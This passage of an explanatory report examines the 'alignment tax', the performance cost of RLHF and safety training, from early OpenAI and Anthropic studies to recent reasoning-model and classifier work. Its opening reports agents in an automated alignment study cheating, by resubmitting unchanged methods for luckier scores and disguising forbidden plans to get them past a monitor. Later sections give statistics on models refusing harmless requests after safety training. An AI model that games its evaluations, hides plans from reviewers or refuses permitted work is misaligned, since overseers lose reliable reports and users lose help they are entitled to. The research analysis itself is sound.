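In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it produced roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That ratio overstates the automated method's advantage, because the usual procedure must address far more than ten faults. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for Petri, an automated auditing tool that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehavior, and the final scores came from Petri too.

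A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported as the best result for a fault came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, confirmed each case. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, which future models might not do.

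The study first appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title fits the evidence better because the agents needed good tests. When they had only one test for a fault, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, and they had no target for faults too new or too rare to have a test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable.

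Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as faults become harder to observe, because some may appear only when an agent works for days. Five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours if each experiment takes 30 minutes, but the same search would take 90 days if each experiment took three days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

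## Early evidence that the cost shrinks as language models grow

Even if supervision is cheap, aligning a model can make it worse at other tasks. Between 2020 and early 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic studied this loss of performance in language models of different sizes. Their larger models usually lost less than their smaller ones, and some of the largest improved.

### Better summaries from a smaller model

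OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts shows how much RLHF could gain on a single task. Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Reinforcement learning then trained it to maximize

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)].

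Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The model in training writes that summary with probability π, and the imitating model it started from would have written it with probability π<sub>0</sub>. The subtracted term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. This penalty keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

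Labelers compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. They preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, but preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. The larger RLHF model did better still. Part of its advantage came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarized news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

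Human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. But Stiennon and colleagues studied summarization, and a model can get better at that while getting worse at arithmetic or translation. Measuring the alignment tax requires testing abilities that the alignment training wasn't meant to improve.

### A prompt of 14 conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues ran such tests at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and tested this through its answers. Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, which is harder to test.

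Their simplest method needed no training. They put before each request a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without tuning it to any test. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. On about 200 questions that asked a model to choose the better of two responses, the prompt improved accuracy and made it rise faster with model size. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but adding it made the largest models markedly less toxic.

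A prompt this long is wasteful, though. The models could read 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the prompt took up about four-fifths of that. The model also had to process it along with each request. The researchers therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. Training minimizes the loss

L(θ) = D<sub>KL</sub>(p<sub>0</sub>(X | C) ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>(X)),

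where C is the prompt and X is some other text. The original model, having read the prompt, gives the text probability p<sub>0</sub>(X | C). The model in training, with parameters θ, gives it probability p<sub>θ</sub>(X) without the prompt. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match.

The researchers ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. At each position in the text, they stored the probabilities of the model's 50 most likely next tokens. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

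Training directly on the 14 conversations, instead of using distillation, would have taught the model to predict those conversations, when the developer wants it to carry on in their manner. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list learns that texts tend to begin with 1, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a text. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, although people who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

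To measure the tax, Askell and colleagues took versions of the models that had extra training on Python code and tested them on two sets of programming problems, with and without the prompt. The smaller models solved noticeably fewer problems with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters solved more.

The prompt may not account for all of the gain, because in the prompted condition the researchers also rewrote each problem as a conversation in which the assistant hands over its code and says that it has tested it. A language model continues text in the way that seems most likely, and code that somebody claims to have tested is probably better than average. The claim of testing could therefore have led the model to write better code.

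On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and distillation lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. The tax therefore did not turn into a gain as models grew, as it did on programming. Changes in the spacing and punctuation of the passages affected scores far more than the prompt did.

### Where preferences beat imitation

Askell and colleagues also compared two ways of learning good behavior. One model learned to imitate the better answer in each pair. The other, a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), learned to score the better answer higher, as the reward model in the 2017 Atari experiments did. The researchers then tested how well each model could tell better answers from worse ones.

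Preference models did much better on tasks where answers differ by degree, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. These tasks were judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and deciding which of two situations was more pleasant. There was little difference on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable.

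The likely reason is that an imitator of ranked answers must either learn only from the very best answers, which are few, or learn from many and copy mediocre ones too. When every correct answer is equally good, an imitator can learn from all of them. The imitators in the programming test also had a strong start because they had already learned from millions of Python files.

This supports the low-tax thesis on the tasks where evidence is most needed. These are tasks such as giving advice or writing, where quality is a matter of degree and developers have no answer key to train on. Askell and colleagues measured only how well models ranked answers, but they expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the preference model it relies on.

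Larger models also made it easier to manage with fewer new human judgments. The researchers first trained preference models on existing public judgments, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and then on the target task. When only 500 comparisons were available for that task, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

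The InstructGPT experiments tested RLHF more broadly, on requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt contained examples of how to follow instructions.

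GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

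On some of the standard tests, however, RLHF made the models worse. The remedy was to continue a little of the original pretraining at the same time. To the reward and its penalty, Ouyang and colleagues added the term

γ E[log π(x)],

where x is a passage of pretraining text and π(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The model then gains by remaining good at predicting ordinary text, and γ sets how much this counts.

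The table shows how scores changed relative to GPT-3 models of the same size, in points on each test's 0-to-100 scale. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading, and HellaSwag tests common sense. The results are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Test | RLHF alone: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining text: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
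| DROP | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| HellaSwag | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

For the largest model, adding pretraining text recovered 78% of the performance lost on SQuADv2, 69% of that lost on translation, and only 15% of that lost on DROP. On HellaSwag, it turned the loss into a gain. It worked better when the prompt included solved examples (the few-shot setting), recovering all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters on DROP and translation.

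The left half of the table doesn't fit the idea that larger models lose less. With RLHF alone, the losses on both reading tests grew with model size, enough to cancel the whole benefit of being larger. The largest model had 135 times as many parameters as the smallest, but after RLHF it scored 43.7 on SQuADv2 and 13.1 on DROP, slightly below the smallest model's 45.4 and 14.7.

Some of this loss may be due to style. The reading tests use a score called F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and a model replies that people aged 25 to 44 were the second largest group, its answer is correct but gets about half the full score. Solved examples show the model how short its answers should be, which would explain why the largest model's loss on DROP was half as large with them. But its loss on SQuADv2 was still 17.8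 points, so style can't explain all of the loss.

Training choices matter as well as model size. Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting point in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, up to 100 times its usual value. Scores on the reading tests still didn't fully recover, and the answers earned much less reward. When they doubled the length of training, with pretraining text mixed in, the same model began above GPT-3 on the reading tests and finished slightly below it.

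Adding pretraining text may also undo some of the alignment. Ouyang and colleagues warn that this text can contain behavior that RLHF is meant to remove. Their smallest model with added pretraining text was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other InstructGPT models were more truthful than their GPT-3 counterparts.

### A loss for small models and a gain for large ones

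*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that the alignment tax falls as models grow. The Anthropic team trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two responses. Others tried to provoke it into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, which the training then treated as the worse one. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, the team did not mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

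Bai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models were much less accurate after alignment training, a loss they call a "severe" tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after the training on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot ones. TriviaQA, which asks for facts, was the only test on which these two models did not improve.

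Harmlessness training was also compatible with specialized skills. When the team applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, the models got better at programming, even though the feedback was about ordinary conversation. A preference model that learned to judge summaries along with helpfulness and harmlessness did as well on each task as a model trained on that task alone.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted with each other. A preference model trained only to recognize helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognizing harmless ones, and vice versa, because refusing is often both the most harmless response and the least helpful. Training on both kinds of data reduced the conflict, especially in larger preference models. These did better at both tasks at once, and their performance depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

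Bai and colleagues give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models. They add that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

### Why larger models might lose less

One possible explanation is that larger models have more spare capacity. If good conduct took up ten million parameters, a figure invented for illustration, it would use three-quarters of Anthropic's smallest model and 0.02% of its largest. None of these studies measured how much capacity alignment uses. Askell and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both point instead to research finding that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

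Larger models may also be better at separating an instruction about how to behave from what they have learned about the task. Fourteen conversations about other subjects mostly distract a small model from the programming problem that follows them, while a large model can adopt the assistant's manner from the conversations and still use everything it has learned about Python.

The difference between zero-shot and few-shot results fits this explanation. A pretrained model given only a question may not work out what kind of answer the test requires. RLHF teaches it to treat the question as a request, so its score rises. Solved examples in the prompt give a model without RLHF the same information, and the advantage of RLHF disappears. The gain that Bai and colleagues found therefore probably came from better use of existing knowledge, with little or no new knowledge added. That would also explain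 why conversation training improved programming but not the recall of facts.

Spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, because with RLHF alone, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT lost more on the reading tests than the smaller models did. A model with room for both old and new skills may still lose an old one if nothing in training rewards keeping it. Including pretraining text in the training provides that reward. The contrast with Anthropic's results might also come from the choice of tests or the reward models. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, whereas Anthropic trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters.

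### How far the trend can be extended

The evidence covers few models. Ouyang and colleagues tested three sizes. Anthropic tested more, but the gains appeared only in the two largest, so the claim that the tax turns negative rests on two models from one company. Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from small models, and their warning applies equally to extrapolating from their own models to much larger ones.

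The comparisons also favored alignment, because the gains in test scores were measured against raw pretrained models. Christiano's unaligned benchmark would be closer to a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The zero-shot gain might well disappear in a comparison with that model, and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness suggests that the aligned model would even perform somewhat worse.

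Larger models may also need more alignment. Askell and colleagues found that, without intervention, toxicity rose with model size. If the performance loss from a given amount of alignment training halves but the amount needed triples, the alignment tax rises by half. Askell and colleagues also caution that the small performance loss from a prompt doesn't mean that "more intensive alignment interventions will incur no cost".

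All of these studies depended on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and there were already signs that they were struggling to do so. In Anthropic's tests of the prompted models, contractors talked to two models side by side and chose the more helpful and honest answers. They preferred the 13-billion-parameter model to the 2.7-billion one 66% of the time, but preferred the 52-billion model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They suspected that the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't see the difference. If so, alignment could have reduced the largest model's ability to that of a model a quarter of its size, and these ratings would hardly have shown it.

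The shrinking tax is good evidence that developers can change a large model's behavior without destroying its knowledge. That removes one reason to expect aligned models to be less capable, and the result should carry over to stronger models if they lose as little knowledge as these did. The evidence doesn't help developers decide which behavior to reward. If reviewers approve work with a flaw that none of them can detect, RLHF will train the model to produce more work with that flaw. Its benchmark scores may not fall at all, in which case the measured tax would be zero even though the model isn't aligned.

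Stiennon and colleagues observed that mistakes in summaries are easy to spot and do little harm, and expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and Leike made a similar point about hard-to-evaluate tasks in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable AI would be different in kind. They still thought it best to start by aligning current models, then study how the methods scaled and try to break them. If researchers repeatedly failed even at that, they would have reason to spend more on alignment and be more cautious about building larger models.

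Even with current models, an easy method such as prompting can fail to produce honesty. Askell and colleagues wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but worried that a prompt would teach it only to sound honest. For example, a model that copies a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model knows, and the researchers call it a major weakness that their tests don't account for this. They therefore measured a low alignment tax for answers that sounded honest to people, and the tax for actual honesty may be much higher.

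## Performance costs measured in current models

Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a model's test score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

Δ<sub>tax</sub> = Φ(θ<sub>pre</sub>) − Φ(θ<sub>safe</sub>),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ<sub>pre</sub> and θ<sub>safe</sub> are the model's parameters before and after. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which rules out the low-tax thesis by definition. The subtraction leaves the question open, but the answer depends on which model counts as "before" and on what the tests measure.

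### Forgetting

Much of the research concerns models forgetting skills they learned in pretraining. Lin, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first taught the model to follow instructions, then repeatedly had it write several responses to each prompt and trained it on those a reward model scored highest.

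As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense scores rose at first and fell later. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore have measured a negative tax on common sense and a positive tax on translation in the same model.

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including early stopping and penalties for changing the parameters. Most of them preserved skills at the expense of reward. The best trade-off usually came from averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF:

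θ<sub>avg</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ.

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the instruction-following model, θ is the model after RLHF, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, an equal average sets it to 0.55. Averaging needs no further training, and the developer can choose α after RLHF is finished. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the other skills, perhaps because those layers represent basic features of language that every task uses.

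A refined version, with a different α for each group of layers, also helped Zephyr-7B-β, a finished model with 7 billion parameters. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, but they show that some of the forgetting had not improved alignment. Lin and colleagues say their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

They also tried mixing in pretraining text, the remedy that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. This did worse than averaging on two of three tests, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suspect that the sample, about 0.01% of the original text, was too small to cover everything the model had learned.

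### Calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose about tenfold after post-training, from 0.007 to 0.074. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams hardly changed, going from 73.7% to 74.0%, so the alignment tax measured by exam scores was slightly negative.

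Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while hiding its uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to answer A being right and 40% to answer B, and it receives a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it gives each answer in proportion to its probability, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes it toward always answering A, and its answers stop showing the 40% probability it assigns to B.

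Reward training also makes outputs less varied. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of RLHF is

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup>,

where π<sub>0</sub> again belongs to the starting model, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two openings for a story are equally likely at first, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the preferred opening becomes e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model chooses it 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. A faint preference among raters can thus remove nearly all the variety. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF carried over to new kinds of input better than imitation did, but made outputs much less diverse.

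Less variety also weakens Leike's proposal to measure a performance tax by the extra sampling needed to recover the loss, because the best of four nearly identical samples is hardly better than the first.

Neither effect depends on whether the reward concerns safety. A model trained only to win high user ratings would also lose calibration and variety. These losses therefore appear in a comparison with a raw pretrained model but may largely disappear in a comparison with Christiano's unaligned benchmark.

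### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest losses in recent studies come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, which its developers made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests, using two datasets separately and going through 1,000 examples five times in each case. Every DirectRefusal example has the same kind of short thought followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought written by a different reasoning model.

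The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
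| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The SafeChain version scored 7.1 points lower than the reasoning model, which is the effect of the safety step alone. It scored 15.5 points higher than the instruction-following model that its developers had started from, as a result of reasoning and safety training together. However, it also gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the instruction-following model.

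The loss of 7.1 points is less certain than it looks because almost half of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The fall there from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems. Few articles on benchmarks account for such uncertainty. In a review of 445 articles, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) in *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 30.9-point loss with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance. Training on 1,000 examples with the same short thought probably taught the model to think less about everything.

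Huang and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning first and safety second seems to involve an unavoidable trade-off. Their results for another model, LIMO-32B, suggest a different reading, because it lost performance without becoming safer. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8.1 points, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A third model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost only 1.0 point on GPQA after safety training on SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell by less than a fifth. SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data reduces performance less when it resembles what the model would have written itself.

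### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that guess. Before training a model on safety examples written by another model or by people, they had it restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original if the restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instruction instead of following it. Then they trained the model in the ordinary way.

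Training a model on unfamiliar wording can damage its performance because less probable tokens produce larger updates. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p. That is 0.1 for a token given 90% probability and 0.99 for one given 1%. Text in another model's style contains more improbable tokens, so training on it changes the parameters more, even when the refusal itself is easy to learn.

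Most of the tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to the one Huang and colleagues studied. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Loss recovered | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
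| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Restating the data raised reasoning scores by 30.2 percentage points on DirectRefusal and 21.2 on R1-ACT compared with plain fine-tuning, but the models still scored 9.1 and 15.5 points below where they started. On STAR-1, the method recovered little. In a run with the 32-billion-parameter model, it recovered 13.1 of the 21.4 points lost.

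In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied how many of them the model had restated. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were restated to 66.4% when all were. Only the wording of the responses differed, so this is good evidence that wording caused much of the loss.

Xie and colleagues reported one run with no loss in reasoning performance. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, together with restated data and a lower learning rate. The model's reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above its starting point, and 98.7% of its responses to harmful requests were safe. The same procedure with the original wording left the safety scores unchanged, so it had apparently taught the model almost nothing. One run on a 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that the tax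 is zero in general, but it shows that a 39-point loss from the same data was avoidable.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Another approach changes the training step rather than the data. A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters increases a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g<sub>s</sub> be the gradient of the safety loss and g<sub>r</sub> the gradient of the loss on general skills. If g<sub>s</sub> and g<sub>r</sub> point in partly opposite directions, a step that improves safety makes general skills worse.

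In a model with only two parameters, g<sub>r</sub> might be (1, 0) and g<sub>s</sub> might be (−3, 4). A safety step along g<sub>s</sub> moves the first parameter in the direction that harms general skills. Removing that part leaves (0, 4), which is 80% as long as the original step, still improves safety, and to a first approximation doesn't affect general skills.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply this to real models. They compute gradients on small sets of examples of several general abilities, refresh them every so often, and remove from each safety gradient whatever lies along them. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the corrected gradient is

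g<sub>s</sub> − U(U<sup>T</sup>g<sub>s</sub>).

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two models already trained to follow instructions. On a combined measure of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, the method raised the average gain from safety training from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. Because the measure includes safety, it doesn't show how much of the lost ability the method recovered. The researchers also regard conflicting gradients as only one cause of this loss, alongside poorly chosen data and badly set thresholds for refusing.

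Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove the component only when it does harm:

g̃<sub>s</sub> = g<sub>s</sub> − [min(0, g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub>) / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²] g<sub>r</sub>.

If g<sub>s</sub> were (3, 4) in the example, the step would help general skills. This formula would leave the step unchanged, but the other method would still reduce it to (0, 4).

SAVeR² combines this correction with reinforcement learning. The model receives separate rewards for considering whether a request is harmful, for keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, for making the two agree, and for offering something useful when it refuses. A language model, GPT-4o, judges these using written guidelines, so although the paper calls the rewards verifiable, they are closer to AI feedback than to checking a mathematical answer. Training also includes mathematics, programming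 and other problems that exercise the model's general skills.

The tests covered three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average went from 45.9% to 47.4%, the 7-billion model's from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion model's from 73.4% to 73.8%. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. These averages support the claim of a very small tax, but the 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the gradient correction it scored 32.5%, so the correction recovered only 1.2 percentage points.

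Sun, Liu and colleagues say that the correction "effectively" eliminates the tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each step. The remaining harm from each step is at most proportional to the square of the step's size, and it can add up over hundreds of steps.

Training the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, for 500 steps on 1,024 processors raised its score for safe reasoning from 38.0 to 73.0 and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 86.6 to 85.3. This is the largest model in any of these studies, but MMLU is the only general test in the main comparison, and knowledge is less likely to decline than long reasoning.

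### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its abilities and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. XSTest measures this with requests that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of them. It refused about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 in the original wording, and 19% after training on R1-ACT.

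Training on as few as ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's safe responses from 38% to 89%, but it then refused 48% of XSTest's harmless requests. Xie and colleagues take the quick change as a sign that the model could already identify harmful requests. The refusals of harmless requests suggest that it had learned only to give a stock refusal when it encountered alarming words. The mix of training examples also matters. The full R1-ACT set includes harmless requests with helpful answers, but when Xie and colleagues used only ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful, refusals on XSTest rose from 19% to 56%.

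Sun, Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their 7-billion-parameter model. Across three tests, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but the model's average score on two of the safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The model's main safety scores match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so its small loss of ability seems to have been measured on the version that refused nearly half of these harmless requests.

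Because these tests consist of borderline requests, the rates overstate the effect on ordinary use. If one request in 200 were borderline, a rise in the refusal rate from 4.7% to 22.3% would mean about nine extra refusals in 10,000 requests. The share would be much higher for a company whose customers work in medicine or computer security.

### When reasoning costs safety

Reasoning can itself make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning the user can switch on and off. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest version (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest (8 billion). Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the increase.

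By contrast, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. The two results are compatible because models from different developers differ in their safety training as well as in whether they reason, and a developer can train a model to use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful.

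Latif and colleagues also restored some safety to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 training prompts. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moved its parameters toward those of the copies that behaved best, while a second term pulled the parameters back toward their starting values. The model gave fewer unsafe responses and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses in both training and the final test, so the improvement needs an independent check.

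### The running cost of classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The main model keeps its abilities, but every exchange takes more computation, and some harmless exchanges get blocked. Leike's measure applies directly, since the overhead is already in units of computation.

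Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers system, from January 2025, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic. For the second version, from January 2026, it reported about 1% extra computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%. At these rates, the first version would wrongly block roughly 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the second roughly 500.

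Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. The first check needs very little computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It examines every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. To take invented figures, if the first check adds 0.2% to the computation for every exchange, the second adds 40% for each exchange it examines, and 2% of exchanges reach it, the total added is 0.2% + 2% × 40% = 1%. A thorough check can therefore add little computation on average if few exchanges need it. The classifiers block certain outputs without changing what the model is trying to do, so the added computation is for a safeguard, not for alignment in Christiano's narrow sense.

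### Costs of alignment or of crude methods

If alignment itself caused a loss in performance, every method that makes a model equally safe should cause the same loss. Most of the loss in reasoning instead depends on the training method. With DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B lost 39 points under plain fine-tuning, 9 when it was trained on data it had restated, and none when it was trained on restated data and only added parameters were updated. In all three cases, more than 96% of its responses to harmful requests were safe. Averaging, restating and projecting all limit how much safety training disturbs the rest of the model, and the losses shrink when they do.

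Refusing harmless requests is more plausibly a drawback of safety itself. A model that can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones will refuse some harmless requests or comply with some harmful ones. In the SAVeR² experiment, training on harmless examples cut these refusals by more than half but made the model slightly less safe. Models should get better at telling the two kinds of request apart as they become more capable, which could reduce the refusals further.

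It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier systems. Apart from DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025, the models in these training experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. Many of the experiments added safety training to a finished reasoning model, while commercial developers can train for safety and reasoning together, as DeepSeek did in R1's last stage. The published losses may therefore overstate the losses in frontier models. Outsiders can't check this because companies rarely release scores from before and after a frontier model's safety training.

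The safety training in these studies mostly taught models to refuse requests that people already recognize as harmful. A model can learn this from ten examples because it can already distinguish such requests from others. None of the studies measured how much performance a system would lose in being made to report honestly on work that its overseers can't check.

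## What the commercial adoption of RLHF shows

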